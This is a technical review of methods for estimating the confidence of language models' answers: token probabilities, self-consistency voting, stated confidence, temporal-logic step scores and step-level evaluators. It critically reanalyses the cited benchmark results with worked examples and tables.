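If the model writes the correct derivation 60% of the time and the faulty one 40% of the time, and each leads to its own answer with probability 0.99, the final token gets 0.99 either way. The model's uncertainty is in which derivation it writes, and a score that uses only the final token doesn't measure it.

Fu, Conde and colleagues (2025), in *Multiple Choice Questions*, had seven models answer the MMLU benchmark twice, once with only a letter and once after step-by-step reasoning. Reasoning raised the average probability of the chosen option for every model, and raised it more when the option was wrong. Wrong answers started with lower probabilities and so had more room to rise, which may explain part of the difference. On questions where a model chose the same option both times, so that reasoning could not have changed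 its accuracy, expected calibration error still rose for all seven models, from 0.06 to 0.21 for Llama 3.1 8B and from 0.07 to 0.09 for GPT-4o.

The final probability may still contain some information about whether the answer is correct. In one of Fu and colleagues' examples, the chosen option had a probability of 94% after coherent but wrong reasoning, compared with over 99% after correct reasoning. Ranking the answers by probability would place the correct one higher, but both would pass a 90% threshold.

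Bahuguna (2026), in *When Self-Consistency Backfires*, compared 64 attempts by Qwen2.5-7B at each of the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA Diamond. Each attempt's margin was the log-probability of the chosen option minus that of the next most likely one. On 69 held-out questions, attempts that disagreed with the model's most common answer had a median margin of at least 20.4, or odds of about 780 million to one. When writing an answer, the model typically gave it a probability near 1, even if most of its other attempts contradicted it.

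Bahuguna infers that the model commits to an answer earlier in the trace, but the margins can't show where. Averaging entropy over the whole trace doesn't solve the problem either, because the traces averaged 602 tokens and the answer token therefore changed the mean by only 0.0005.

### When repeated attempts agree on a wrong answer

Self-consistency can catch an error in one trace because other traces will reach different answers, so it misses an error that most traces share. Suppose 30% of a model's attempts at a question are right and 50% give the same wrong answer. A majority vote over 64 attempts would then be right less than 5% of the time. In Bahuguna's experiment, voting lowered Qwen2.5-7B's accuracy on 56.6% of the questions. Average accuracy still rose from 34.2% to 36.9%, because the gains on other questions were larger.

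High agreement does not guarantee a correct answer in larger models either. Ding (2026), in *When LLMs Agree, Are They Right?*, analysed 265,000 samples from OpenAI's GPT-4.1 family, which 53 people on a graduate course had collected. In 77% of the GPQA Diamond cases, at least 80% of GPT-4.1's 50 attempts gave the same answer, and 48% of those majority answers were wrong. GPT-4.1 mini reached that level of agreement less often and was wrong 36% of the time when it did. The participants wrote their own prompts and did not record the exact model versions. Ding therefore repeated the comparison on 48 questions with recorded versions, and GPT-4.1's answers again agreed more than the mini model's but were no more accurate.

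Some of this agreement came from the order of the options. When Ding shuffled the options, GPT-4.1 mini's majority answer had the same content as before on only 35% of questions, compared with 56% for GPT-4.1.

*Too Consistent to Detect* (Tan, Sun and colleagues, 2025) defines a self-consistent error as a wrong default answer whose meaning is repeated in all 15 further random samples. On SciQ, a set of science questions, larger Qwen and Llama models made far fewer inconsistent errors than smaller ones, but about the same number of self-consistent errors or slightly more. Self-consistent errors therefore make up a growing share of errors as models get larger.

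### The same model with reasoning on and off

Reasoning models usually differ from ordinary ones in their training as well, so comparing the two doesn't isolate the effect of reasoning on errors. *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* avoids this problem by comparing each of two Qwen3 models with reasoning on and off, over eight answers per problem.

The study's collision index is the probability that two wrong answers to the same problem, drawn at random, are identical. If n samples are wrong and nₐ of them give the wrong answer a, then

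C = Σₐ nₐ(nₐ − 1) / (n(n − 1))

If eight wrong samples split 6 and 2 between two answers, C is (6 × 5 + 2 × 1) / (8 × 7), or 0.57. If they are spread evenly over four answers, C is (4 × 2 × 1) / 56, or 0.14. A correct answer with two or three votes could win in the second case but would lose to the six identical wrong votes in the first.

The table shows the average index over problems with at least two wrong samples.

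| Benchmark | 8B, off | 8B, on | 32B, off | 32B, on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | 0.379 | 0.509 | 0.297 | 0.487 |
| AIME | 0.141 | 0.263 | 0.096 | 0.193 |
| AMC | 0.218 | 0.253 | 0.163 | 0.594 |
| GPQA-Diamond | 0.650 | 0.771 | 0.609 | 0.744 |
| MMLU-Pro | 0.601 | 0.748 | 0.590 | 0.771 |

Wrong answers matched each other more often when reasoning was on in all ten comparisons. The match rates on multiple-choice questions are high partly because there are few wrong options. Choosing at random among the three wrong options on GPQA-Diamond would give a rate of 0.33, but the models are well above that with reasoning on or off. The individual differences are uncertain, and only six of the ten have 95% intervals that exclude zero, so the main evidence is that the direction is the same across two models and five benchmarks.

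With reasoning on, a model makes fewer mistakes, so its average covers fewer and probably harder problems. On MATH-500, the 8B model had at least two wrong samples on 25 problems with reasoning on and 117 with it off. Althoubi therefore repeated the comparison using only problems where both modes had at least two wrong samples. The index was higher with reasoning on in all nine comparisons that had enough such problems, and the median increase was 0.124, down from 0.133 before matching. The 8B model also gave fewer distinct answers on MATH-500 with reasoning on (339 versus 522), but this is weaker evidence because fewer mistakes would reduce the count anyway.

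This concentration of errors affects the vote only when correct samples are in the minority. With three correct samples and five wrong ones, the vote succeeds if the wrong answers split 2, 2 and 1 but fails if four of them agree. Averaged over the ten comparisons, problems with three or fewer correct samples out of eight made up 36.9% of the total with reasoning off and 13.6% with it on. The spread of errors can therefore decide the vote on about 2.7 times fewer problems with reasoning on. Both percentages include problems with no correct sample, where voting cannot produce the right answer.

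The two effects roughly cancel out. Across the study's eight configurations, voting over eight samples removed about a quarter of the errors on MATH-500, both with reasoning and without. When the correct samples were in the minority, voting still gave the right answer in 9.8% of cases with reasoning and 14.4% without. The lower rate with reasoning fits the idea that concentrated errors harm voting, but the difference could be due to chance (p = 0.10).

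Althoubi says error concentration made agreement a poor guide in Bahuguna's experiment. That can't be the whole explanation, because Bahuguna's models had no reasoning mode.

### Why confidence weights don't repair the vote

Weighting each vote by a confidence score can overturn a wrong majority only if the correct samples score sufficiently higher than the wrong ones. Suppose six samples give the same wrong answer and two give the right one. The right answer wins only if the average weight of its samples is more than three times that of the wrong ones. If the weights are final-token probabilities, which are all close to one, the wrong answer still wins.

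Althoubi tested seven methods of weighting votes, based on signals such as log-probability, length and hedging, on eight model configurations and five benchmarks. None of the 280 combinations significantly beat plain majority voting after correction for the number of tests. Without the correction, only five had p-values below 0.05, fewer than the 14 or so expected by chance. The weighted and plain votes gave the same result in 98.5% of cases. In the rest, the weighted vote was right 56.3% of the time, so weighting may help slightly, but it could change average accuracy by at most 1.5 percentage points. The tests don't cover methods that discard low-confidence samples before the vote.

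The relationship between a signal and correctness can also reverse when a model reasons. Althoubi fitted a linear formula to predict correctness from six signals, including agreement, length and the log-probability of the answer. For the 8B model, the weight on answer log-probability was +0.129 with reasoning off and −0.176 with it on. With reasoning on, a more probable answer was more likely to be wrong when the other five signals were held fixed. The 32B model showed no such reversal, as its weight was negative in both modes (−0.080 off and −0.379 on).

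These weights come from a single fit per model and have no error margins. Because the formula also includes agreement, a negative weight on log-probability doesn't mean that log-probability alone ranks answers backwards. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, measured option probabilities on their own in a much larger Qwen3 model, with 235 billion parameters. Without reasoning, their AUROC was 0.73 and 0.71 on two benchmarks. With reasoning, it was 0.56 and 0.54, close to chance but not below it.

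### Where inflated stated confidence comes from

A model asked to rate its answer can take the whole trace into account, so its stated confidence could in principle reveal uncertainty that the final token does not. To test what these ratings measure, Kumaran had four models without reasoning answer questions from two benchmarks and rate their confidence. In a separate, later step, the models decided whether to give each answer to a user or say "I don't know". On both benchmarks, every model's rating on a ten-level scale predicted this decision better than it predicted correctness, by 0.05 to 0.26 in AUROC.

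That gap could arise even if the ratings were only a noisy estimate of correctness. If a model withholds every answer it rates below some threshold, the ratings will predict its decisions almost perfectly, however poorly they predict correctness. Kumaran therefore subtracted the part of each rating that the option probabilities could predict. The remainder still predicted the decision to answer (median AUROC 0.64) but predicted correctness no better than chance (0.49). Stated confidence thus partly measures the model's willingness to give an answer, whether or not the answer is right.

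This readiness is also detectable in the model's activations. In Gemma 4 31B, a simple classifier applied to the activations just after the answer predicted the later decision with an AUROC of about 0.94. A similar classifier trained to predict correctness reached only about 0.66.

*Wired for Overconfidence* traces inflated ratings to specific components in two models with three billion parameters, one from the Qwen2.5 family and one from Llama 3.2. The researchers took prompts containing a model's own confident wrong answer and changed only the answer, replacing it with the correct one. They identified which internal connections were responsible for the resulting change in the model's preference for high ratings over low ones. Cutting the 3,000 most important connections, less than 0.6% of the total, removed 74–79% of that preference on two question sets. The most important components were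 in the middle and late layers.

The researchers searched for these connections using only errors where inserting the correct answer sharply lowered confidence. Other confident errors may have different causes.

Adjusting the ten most important components while the model gave its rating reduced ECE on PopQA from 0.492 to 0.111 for Qwen and from 0.570 to 0.020 for Llama. However, a slightly weaker adjustment gave Llama a better Brier score (0.146 versus 0.161) despite a higher ECE of 0.063. The stronger adjustment probably lowered all the ratings and reduced the difference between those for right and wrong answers.

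Reasoning can also improve stated confidence. Yoon, Kim and colleagues (*Reasoning Models Better Express Their Confidence*, 2025) found that reasoning models were better calibrated than ordinary models in 33 of 36 settings. They also found that calibration improved as the trace went on in reasoning models, but not in ordinary ones. They attribute the better calibration to habits such as backtracking and trying alternatives. A trace that revisits its first conclusion gives the model more reason to lower its stated confidence than one that goes straight to an answer. These results are compatible with those of Fu and colleagues, who measured token probabilities in ordinary models prompted to reason step by step.

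### What each signal can still separate

Tan and colleagues measured how well several signals distinguish correct answers from self-consistent errors and, in a separate comparison, from inconsistent errors. One signal, semantic entropy, is computed by grouping sampled answers by meaning, and it is low when most answers fall into one group. The table shows AUROCs for Llama 3.1 8B on SciQ.

| Signal | Self-consistent errors | Inconsistent errors |
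|---|---|---|
| Semantic entropy | 0.46 | 0.88 |
| P(True) | 0.63 | 0.76 |
| Token probability | 0.63 | 0.82 |
| Probe of the model's activations | 0.79 | 0.92 |
| Probe with a second model | 0.87 | 0.94 |

Semantic entropy fails almost by definition, since self-consistent errors are the ones where all the samples agree. The other rows show that token probability and P(True) retain a weak signal, and that the model's activations contain much more information than its output does. But the probe needs graded answers for training, and its AUROC fell from 0.79 to 0.73 when Tan and colleagues trained it on a different set of questions.

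When both types of error are present, agreement still works well. With reasoning on, Althoubi found that agreement had AUROCs of 0.92 and 0.94 on MATH-500 for the two Qwen3 models, and 0.81 and 0.83 on the other four benchmarks combined. All four values were slightly higher with reasoning off. Combining agreement with five other signals gave no average improvement on benchmarks other than the one used to fit the combination.

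The final token's probability can help compare questions but not attempts at the same question. Across Bahuguna's questions, 82.0% of correct attempts had a margin above 10, compared with 76.2% of wrong ones. Among attempts at the same question, the margins of correct and wrong attempts did not detectably differ. The margin might therefore help a developer choose which questions to send to a person, but not which of several conflicting answers to trust.

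Testing the trace itself may work better for that choice. Bahuguna cites an experiment in which Iwase and colleagues (2026) cut reasoning traces short and had the model write new endings. The new endings reached the original answer more often for correct traces than for wrong ones, with AUROCs of 0.54 to 0.80 among attempts at the same problem.

Stated confidence sometimes carries information about correctness that the final token's probability no longer does. For the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3 model with reasoning on, Kumaran found an AUROC of 0.70 for stated confidence on MMLU-Pro and 0.54 for option probability. On SimpleQA, a set of factual questions, both measures were close to chance.

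A second model can catch some errors that the first one repeats. The probe in the last row of the table also uses the activations of Qwen2.5-14B as it reads Llama's answer. Tan and colleagues chose this approach because models seldom share self-consistent errors. Llama 3.1 70B consistently made the same error on only 9.6% of the questions where Qwen2.5-14B made a self-consistent one.

Ding found much more overlap, but counted only questions that both models got wrong. When GPT-4.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 were both wrong on a GPQA question, they chose the same wrong option in 10 of 14 cases (71%), compared with 38% expected by chance. A second model is therefore most useful when it answers correctly, and agreement between two models doesn't prove that they are right. GPT-4.1 and three Claude models all got the same 6 of 46 questions wrong, although the answer key may be wrong for some of them.

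## Temporal logic applied to step-by-step confidence

A low-confidence step in the middle of a trace might indicate a mistake that the final token's probability doesn't reflect, but hundreds of predictable tokens can outweigh that step in an average over the whole trace. In *Confidence over Time*, Mao and colleagues therefore keep a separate confidence value for each step and look for patterns in how these values rise and fall. They present this as a remedy for single scores that depend on length, verbosity and stylistic filler.

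### Steps, formulas and robustness

The method first divides a response into consecutive segments, such as sentences or explicit reasoning steps. It needs the same rule throughout a task but doesn't prescribe one. The confidence of step j is the arithmetic mean of the probabilities of its Lⱼ tokens:

sⱼ = (1 / Lⱼ) × Σ P(token | question and all earlier tokens)

A trace of n steps thus becomes a sequence of n numbers between 0 and 1.

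Signal Temporal Logic, a formal language for describing how a measured quantity changes over time, then expresses patterns in this sequence. Its simplest formula is a comparison, such as "confidence at step t is at least μ". The robustness of the formula is the margin by which the comparison holds, sₜ − μ. A positive value means that the trace satisfies the formula, and a negative value means that it doesn't. Two operators extend the comparison to a range of steps:

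robustness of "always at least μ" = minimum over t of (sₜ − μ)

robustness of "eventually at least μ" = maximum over t of (sₜ − μ)

"Always" takes the minimum because a single weak step breaks the rule. "Eventually" takes the maximum because a single strong step satisfies it.

Suppose a trace has four steps with confidences of 0.90, 0.85, 0.60 and 0.88, and the threshold is 0.70. The margins are 0.20, 0.15, −0.10 and 0.18. "Always above 0.70" has a robustness of −0.10, the margin of the third step, and "eventually above 0.70" has a robustness of +0.20, the margin of the first. The mean confidence is 0.81, which is above the threshold even though the third step is below it.

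A formula can also cover only part of the trace, or the change from one step to the next. The largest drop in the example is 0.25, from the second step to the third, so "no drop larger than 0.20" has a robustness of −0.05. Operators can also be nested, as in "at some point, two steps in a row are above 0.70". The lower margins in the three adjacent pairs are 0.15, −0.10 and −0.10, and the formula's robustness is the highest of these, +0.15.

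### Searching for patterns of success and failure

Mao and colleagues search for formulas rather than choosing them by hand. They start from 14 simple templates and look for versions and combinations that separate correct traces from incorrect ones. Joining the templates in pairs with "and" gives 91 candidates, joining them with "or" gives another 91, and nesting adds many more. To build nested formulas, the search computes a formula's robustness at every step and applies the templates to the resulting sequence.

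Every candidate has adjustable numbers, such as its threshold and the range of steps it covers. The search fits them to graded answers by minimising the log loss

loss = −[c × log p̂ + (1 − c) × log(1 − p̂)]

where c is 1 for a correct answer and 0 for a wrong one, and p̂ is the robustness converted to a value between 0 and 1. For patterns of failure, the labels are reversed, so that high robustness indicates a wrong answer.

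The patterns the search found most often in correct traces were high confidence at every step, at the start or at the end, and no sharp drops. In incorrect traces, the most frequent patterns were a low-confidence step anywhere, a low-confidence step near the end, a sharp drop, and a "recovery" pattern that requires both a low-confidence step and a high-confidence one.

Three of these four failure patterns are success patterns with the sign reversed. In the example, "eventually below 0.70" has a robustness of 0.70 − 0.60, or +0.10, while "always above 0.70" has −0.10. With the same threshold and range, the two formulas contain the same information. Both are versions of the minimum rule, which tends to penalise long traces.

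### One number again

The best thresholds varied considerably between questions, so Mao and colleagues keep the formulas fixed and train a second network to choose their parameters for each question. This hypernetwork, a network whose output is the parameters of another model, receives an encoding of the question and a summary of the step confidences, such as their mean, variance and slope. It sets the thresholds, the ranges of steps and two further numbers, α and β, that convert robustness ρ to a confidence score:

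p̂ = 1 / (1 + exp(−(αρ + β)))

This is the sigmoid function, which maps any number to a value between 0 and 1. A larger α makes the score change more sharply with robustness, and β sets the point where the score crosses 0.5. With α = 10 and β = 0, the example's robustness of −0.10 becomes a confidence of 0.27.

When there are several formulas, the method replaces each failure score p̂ with 1 − p̂ and takes a weighted combination of all the scores. The result is a single number for the whole response, like the scores the method is meant to improve on. A developer can still inspect the sequence of steps to see which one caused a low score.

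### Filler between steps and inside them

The effect of filler on this method depends on where it appears. Suppose the model restates its conclusion in four extra steps at the end of the example trace, each with a confidence of 0.95. The mean confidence rises from 0.81 to 0.88, but the robustness of "always above 0.70" stays at −0.10 because the third step still has the lowest confidence.

Suppose instead that the third step consists of two tokens with probabilities of 0.9 and 0.3, which average 0.60. If the model adds six filler tokens at 0.99 without changing the step's meaning, the step's mean rises to 7.14 / 8, or 0.89. The lowest step is now the second, at 0.85, so robustness rises from −0.10 to +0.15. With the same α and β as before, the final confidence rises from 0.27 to 0.82, although the uncertain token still has a probability of 0.3. Even one filler token would raise the weak step's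 mean to 0.73, which is above the threshold.

This table compares both kinds of filler for several formulas. All the numbers are illustrations, not measurements.

| Score | Original trace | Four steps added at the end | Six fillers in the weak step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mean of the steps | 0.81 | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Always above 0.70 | −0.10 | −0.10 | +0.15 |
| Eventually above 0.70 | +0.20 | +0.25 | +0.20 |
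| Last two steps above 0.70 | −0.10 | +0.25 | +0.18 |
| No drop larger than 0.20 | −0.05 | −0.05 | +0.15 |

Extra steps don't affect an "always" formula that covers the whole trace, but they do affect formulas that check only the last two steps, because the low-confidence step is no longer one of them. Filler inside the low-confidence step raises its average confidence, so the formulas that would have detected it no longer do. Mao and colleagues criticise the same averaging over tokens in single scores, and here it is applied to each step.

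The placement of step boundaries can therefore determine the result. The six filler tokens leave the weak step at 0.60 if they form their own sentence, but hide the uncertain token's low confidence if they share a sentence with it. Mao and colleagues acknowledge that the choice of segments may affect the confidence values, but they don't compare different choices.

Extra steps can change even the "always" score because the method replaces the minimum with an approximation called a soft-min. It does this because training requires functions whose output changes smoothly with every input. One common version is −(1/κ) × log Σ exp(−κrₜ), where rₜ is the margin at step t and κ controls how closely the result follows the true minimum. With κ = 10, the four added steps lower the example's robustness from −0.12 to −0.13. With another common version, a weighted average that gives most of the weight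 to the smallest margins, the same steps raise robustness from −0.06 to −0.03. Both effects are small here but grow with the number of added steps.

The four added steps could also change the final score through the hypernetwork, even if the robustness under the old threshold stays the same. If the hypernetwork's inputs include the mean step confidence, which rises from 0.81 to 0.88 with the added steps, it may output a different threshold or β.

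### Results on four benchmarks

Mao and colleagues tested the method on Qwen3-8B, Gemma-3-12B and Llama-3-8B. The four benchmarks were SciQ, CLadder (questions about cause and effect), mathematics questions from the Gaokao (China's college entrance exam), and BIG-Bench Hard (BBH, difficult reasoning tasks). All questions were multiple choice or had two possible answers. They trained the method on part of each dataset and averaged the results over five held-out parts.

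The table compares it with the average token probability over the whole response and, for AUROC, with self-consistency.

| Model and benchmark | ECE, average probability | ECE, temporal logic | AUROC, average probability | AUROC, temporal logic | AUROC, self-consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3, SciQ | 0.055 | 0.005 | 0.505 | 0.521 | 0.789 |
| Qwen3, CLadder | 0.200 | 0.035 | 0.718 | 0.735 | 0.726 |
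| Qwen3, Math | 0.150 | 0.109 | 0.800 | 0.777 | 0.765 |
| Qwen3, BBH | 0.339 | 0.052 | 0.536 | 0.650 | 0.595 |
| Gemma3, SciQ | 0.396 | 0.048 | 0.551 | 0.581 | 0.586 |
| Gemma3, CLadder | 0.127 | 0.018 | 0.644 | 0.667 | 0.597 |
| Gemma3, Math | 0.153 | 0.131 | 0.821 | 0.836 | 0.797 |
| Gemma3, BBH | 0.209 | 0.039 | 0.548 | 0.661 | 0.675 |
| Llama, SciQ | 0.546 | 0.054 | 0.529 | 0.557 | 0.628 |
| Llama, CLadder | 0.402 | 0.009 | 0.507 | 0.519 | 0.553 |
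| Llama, Math | 0.550 | 0.103 | 0.511 | 0.569 | 0.554 |
| Llama, BBH | 0.510 | 0.012 | 0.567 | 0.586 | 0.554 |

Temporal logic has a lower ECE than average token probability in all 12 comparisons, often by a wide margin. Its AUROC is higher in 11 of the 12, but the median gain is only about 0.02. The exception is Qwen3 on mathematics, where AUROC falls from 0.800 to 0.777. The larger gains are both on BBH, 0.114 for Qwen3 and 0.113 for Gemma3. BBH combines many kinds of task, so if accuracy differs between them, some of this gain could come from recognising which task a trace belongs to.

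Self-consistency has a higher AUROC than temporal logic in five of the 12 comparisons, most clearly for Qwen3 on SciQ. But it needs several samples per question, while temporal logic needs only one and took 0.55 seconds per example.

The method's largest loss is in the Brier score for Gemma3 on SciQ, at 0.245 compared with 0.049 for self-consistency. These two figures probably don't describe the same set of answers. A well-calibrated score has a Brier score of at most about a(1 − a), where a is accuracy, so 0.245 would imply that roughly half the answers were right. Self-consistency had an AUROC of only 0.586, which means that many wrong answers scored at least as high as right ones. The squared errors of a right answer and a wrong answer that scored at least as high add up to at least 0.5, so a Brier score of 0.049 is possible only if accuracy was above about 76% or below about 24%.

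Another baseline, InternalInspector, uses the model's internal states. Its printed results for Gemma3 on BBH, an ECE of 0.995 and a Brier score of 0.001, can't both be correct, because a Brier score can never be smaller than the square of the ECE.

### Good calibration with weak separation

For Llama on BBH, the temporal logic score has an excellent ECE of 0.012 but an AUROC of only 0.586. A score can have both by staying close to the model's average accuracy. Suppose a model answers 200 questions and gets half right. A score gives 0.6 to 100 answers, of which 60 are right, and 0.4 to the other 100, of which 40 are right. Confidence matches accuracy in both groups, so the ECE is zero. But of the 10,000 pairs with one right and one wrong answer, the right answer scores higher in 3,600 and ties in 4,800. Ties count as half, so the AUROC is (3,600 + 2,400) / 10,000, or 0.60.

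If a developer showed users only the better group, 40% of those answers would still be wrong, and the developer would have withheld 40 correct answers. The confidence score would have a Brier score of 0.24, compared with 0.25 for a constant confidence of 0.5. Llama's Brier score on BBH was 0.232. Calibration and AUROC are distinct enough that *How Reliable are Confidence Estimators for Large Reasoning Models?* (2026) plots them on separate axes.

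The result for Qwen3 on SciQ is even closer to what a constant confidence score would give. An ECE of 0.005 and a Brier score of 0.025 imply that the model was right about 97% of the time, and giving every answer a confidence of 0.97 would produce almost the same ECE and Brier score. The AUROC of 0.521 is also close to the 0.5 of a constant score.

Some of the weak separation may be unavoidable on questions with only two answers, such as those in CLadder, because lucky guesses lower the highest possible AUROC. But that doesn't explain the larger differences between methods on the same benchmark.

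### Were the baselines recalibrated?

The ECE comparison favours the temporal logic method because that method uses graded answers to set α, β and its thresholds. Mao and colleagues describe no such adjustment for average token probability, stated confidence or self-consistency. Average token probability was not designed to estimate accuracy. A response made of predictable words can average 0.95 whether the model is right 50% or 90% of the time. Fitting a simple curve to graded answers would remove much of the resulting calibration error.

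An earlier version of the method shows how much recalibration can achieve. In *Temporalizing Confidence*, Mao, Bisliouk and colleagues (2025) wrote three temporal formulas by hand and tuned their thresholds on a validation set. They tested the formulas with Qwen-7B on 432 Gaokao mathematics questions and two rewritten versions of each. Unlike the 2026 paper, this one included two standard recalibration methods. Temperature scaling adjusts all confidences with a single fitted number, and histogram binning replaces each confidence with the accuracy observed among similar values.

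| Method | ECE, token probabilities | ECE, self-evaluation |
|---|---|---|
| One score for the response | 0.324 | 0.692 |
| Temperature scaling | 0.246 | 0.158 |
| Histogram binning | 0.139 | 0.095 |
| Average over steps | 0.141 | 0.542 |
| Average over smoothed steps (best) | 0.107 | 0.486 |
| Temporal formula without smoothing (best) | 0.170 | 0.082 |
| Temporal formula with smoothing (best) | 0.114 | 0.076 |

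For self-evaluation, histogram binning accounts for almost all of the improvement, and the remaining difference from the best formula is smaller than the variation between runs. For token probabilities, which the 2026 method uses, the formulas were no better than an average over smoothed steps. One of the smoothing rules limits each step's confidence to the lowest earlier value plus a small margin, so a low value early on limits all later ones. That rule gave the 0.107 in the table without any temporal logic.

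AUROC allows a fairer comparison than ECE in the 2026 results, because recalibrating a baseline with an increasing curve could lower its ECE but would not change its AUROC. On CLadder with Qwen3, ECE falls from 0.200 to 0.035, but AUROC rises only from 0.718 to 0.735. Most of the improvement in ECE could therefore come from using labels.

Even that small rise in AUROC may not come from temporal patterns. When Mao and colleagues tested their formulas with one set of parameters for all questions, the AUROC was 0.719, almost the same as for average token probability. The remaining gain appeared when the hypernetwork adjusted the parameters for each question. The hypernetwork receives the question, so it may have learned which questions are hard. A test that gave it the question but no step confidences would separate this effect from the temporal patterns. The BBH results are stronger evidence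 for the patterns, since the fixed formulas alone raised Qwen3's AUROC there from 0.536 to 0.643.

The number of formulas hardly affected the AUROC, which was 0.610 with one success pattern and one failure pattern and 0.617 with five of each. The difference is about as large as the variation between folds.

### Patterns of failure transfer better

Mao and colleagues ran the search separately on each benchmark and compared the resulting sets of formulas to see whether the patterns depend on the task. They measured overlap with the Jaccard index, which is the number of formulas two sets share divided by the number of distinct formulas in the two sets combined. Across the three models, the average index over pairs of benchmarks was 0.74 to 0.81 for failure patterns and 0.47 to 0.55 for success patterns.

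They then took formulas found on BBH and applied them to the other three benchmarks. This table shows the ECE for Qwen3.

| Formulas | SciQ | CLadder | Math |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success and failure patterns from BBH | 0.506 | 0.258 | 0.354 |
| Failure patterns from BBH only | 0.176 | 0.084 | 0.146 |
| Patterns from the same benchmark, fixed parameters | 0.005 | 0.057 | 0.082 |
| Patterns from the same benchmark, adjusted per question | 0.005 | 0.035 | 0.109 |

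Across the three models, leaving out the success patterns lowered ECE in eight of nine comparisons, but for Llama on mathematics ECE rose from 0.077 to 0.106. AUROC improved in only five of the nine, and no AUROC difference was larger than 0.03. When transferred, failure patterns alone therefore mainly improve calibration and have little effect on how well the score separates right answers from wrong ones.

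Mao and colleagues conclude that failures look similar across tasks while correct reasoning takes different forms. The mirrored formulas complicate this explanation, because if "a low step somewhere" reliably indicates failure on every task, then "no low step anywhere" should indicate success just as reliably. The difference may come from the thresholds the search fitted for each class or the combinations it selected, rather than from any deeper difference between right and wrong reasoning.

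### The missing test of length

Mao and colleagues claim that single confidence scores depend on length and verbosity, but they don't test whether their own score depends on them less. They don't report how their score correlates with trace length, test it on padded traces, or compare it with a baseline that uses only length. Their ECE comparisons don't answer the question, because a score can be well calibrated on ordinary traces and still rely on length.

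The length-only baseline matters because length alone can predict errors well, as it did on MATH-500 in *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices*. Length usually predicts errors less well on multiple-choice questions, so measuring its effect on these four benchmarks requires a direct comparison. Mao and colleagues could have made one by counting the tokens in the traces they already had.

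The number of steps would be a useful second baseline, because "always" and "eventually" depend directly on it. The padding test would need two versions, one with extra filler steps and one with extra words inside existing steps, because the invented example suggests that the method handles them very differently.

Another method comes closer to controlling for length. Liu, Liu and Ran (2026), in *Confidence Geometry Reveals Trace-Level Correctness in Large Language Model Reasoning*, trained a small network, NeuralConf, to predict whether an answer was correct from its sequence of token confidences, without access to the question or the text. The confidence value at each token is the average negative log-probability of the 20 most likely candidates. It is high when one candidate has nearly all the probability, because the other 19 are then very unlikely. The sequences came from a 1.5-billion-parameter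 DeepSeek model, which gave 128 answers to each of 1,200 questions from GSM8K, MATH and MMLU. No question appeared in both the training and the test data.

Liu and colleagues gave the network either the first or the last part of each trace, capped at the same number of tokens. The last part generally predicted correctness better. They also moved a 64-token window along the traces and found that windows near the end were usually more informative. Since every window is the same size, the amount of text the network sees can't explain this trend.

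These tests control for the length of the input but not for the length of the full trace. The last 64 tokens of a long trace may differ systematically from those of a short one, and the network could learn that difference. Liu and colleagues report no length-only baseline either. Their result also points to a weakness in formulas about the end of a trace. If the end holds the most information, those formulas are the most useful, but a few confident closing sentences can push a weak step outside the range they check.

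Weighting votes with NeuralConf improved accuracy only slightly over majority voting, from 93.3% to 94.1% on GSM8K, 94.7% to 94.9% on MATH and 81.7% to 82.4% on MMLU. With 300 test questions per benchmark, each gain amounts to one or two questions.

### Carrying earlier doubt forward

*Recurrent Confidence Chain* (Mao and Venkat, 2026) replaces the temporal formulas with a running average. It first computes a confidence qᵢ for each step from the probabilities of the tokens closely related to the previous step, which should filter out some irrelevant words. It then updates the overall score as pᵢ = δqᵢ + (1 − δ)pᵢ₋₁, so doubt about an early step lowers the scores after it. The best values of δ were usually between 0.2 and 0.6. If δ is 0.4 and the filter changes nothing, the four steps of the earlier example give scores of 0.90, 0.88, 0.77 and 0.81. But the effect of the doubt fades with every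 further step. Four extra steps at 0.95 raise the final score to 0.93, compared with 0.88 for a plain average, so this method can be more sensitive to padding at the end. On Gaokao mathematics with Qwen3-8B, its ECE was 3.6%, compared with 10.1% for the best baseline, an attention-based method called UQAC. On CLadder with Gemma3-12B, its ECE was 11.0%, compared with 10.1% for UQAC. Mao and Venkat report neither AUROC nor a test of how length affects the scores.

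*Quantifying Faithful Confidence Expression in Large Reasoning Models* (Gani, Meskin and colleagues, 2026) applied this running average and two other estimators to the same traces. On competition problems from AIME, the running average gave QwQ-32B a higher confidence score than an eight-billion-parameter DeepSeek model (0.885 against 0.763). An estimator based on the 20 or so most likely tokens at each position gave the DeepSeek model the higher score (0.909 against 0.795).

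## Scoring each step with an evaluator

Temporal formulas and running averages compute step scores from token probabilities. A developer can instead have an evaluator, usually another language model, read each step and rate it. Mavi, Jaroria and Sun (2025), in *Self-Evaluating LLMs for Multi-Step Tasks*, compared step-by-step scoring with a single score for the whole response. Their aim was failure detection, or flagging responses that are probably wrong.

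### Two tasks and seven scorers

The first task is GSM8K with a calculator. At each step the model writes a formula, has a program evaluate it, and uses the result in the next step. Problems take 5.1 steps on average. The second task is CoQA, a set of conversations, each about a passage, in which later questions often depend on earlier answers. Each turn counts as a step, and conversations average 13.5 turns. A fine-tuned Llama model with 11 billion parameters answered the questions in both tasks, and GPT-5 graded its answers and steps against references. The researchers checked 100 samples from each dataset by hand and found over 96% of the grades accurate.

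The study tested seven scorers. The simplest is the answering model's own stated confidence. Two others are Llama 3.2 11B and GPT-4.1 mini, each prompted to rate the response. A regression model, which is a copy of Llama, is trained on graded responses to output a number between 0 and 1. A reward model is trained on pairs of right and wrong responses to score the right one higher. The last two scorers need access to the answering model's internals. Self-certainty measures how far its token probabilities are from an even spread over the vocabulary, and the activation classifier is a probe of its final hidden states.

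This table shows the AUROC of each scorer.

| Scorer | GSM8K, whole | GSM8K, steps | CoQA, whole | CoQA, steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 0.556 | 0.546 | 0.502 | 0.624 |
| Llama 3.2 11B, prompted | 0.586 | 0.676 | 0.522 | 0.613 |
| GPT-4.1 mini, prompted | 0.880 | 0.670 | 0.548 | 0.665 |
| Regression model | 0.843 | 0.907 | 0.689 | 0.952 |
| Reward model | 0.450 | not tested | 0.381 | 0.493 |
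| Self-certainty | 0.649 | 0.395 | 0.523 | 0.849 |
| Activation classifier | 0.608 | 0.750 | 0.792 | 0.919 |

Step scores raise AUROC for all seven scorers on CoQA. On GSM8K, they raise it for three scorers, lower it sharply for two and barely change it for stated confidence.

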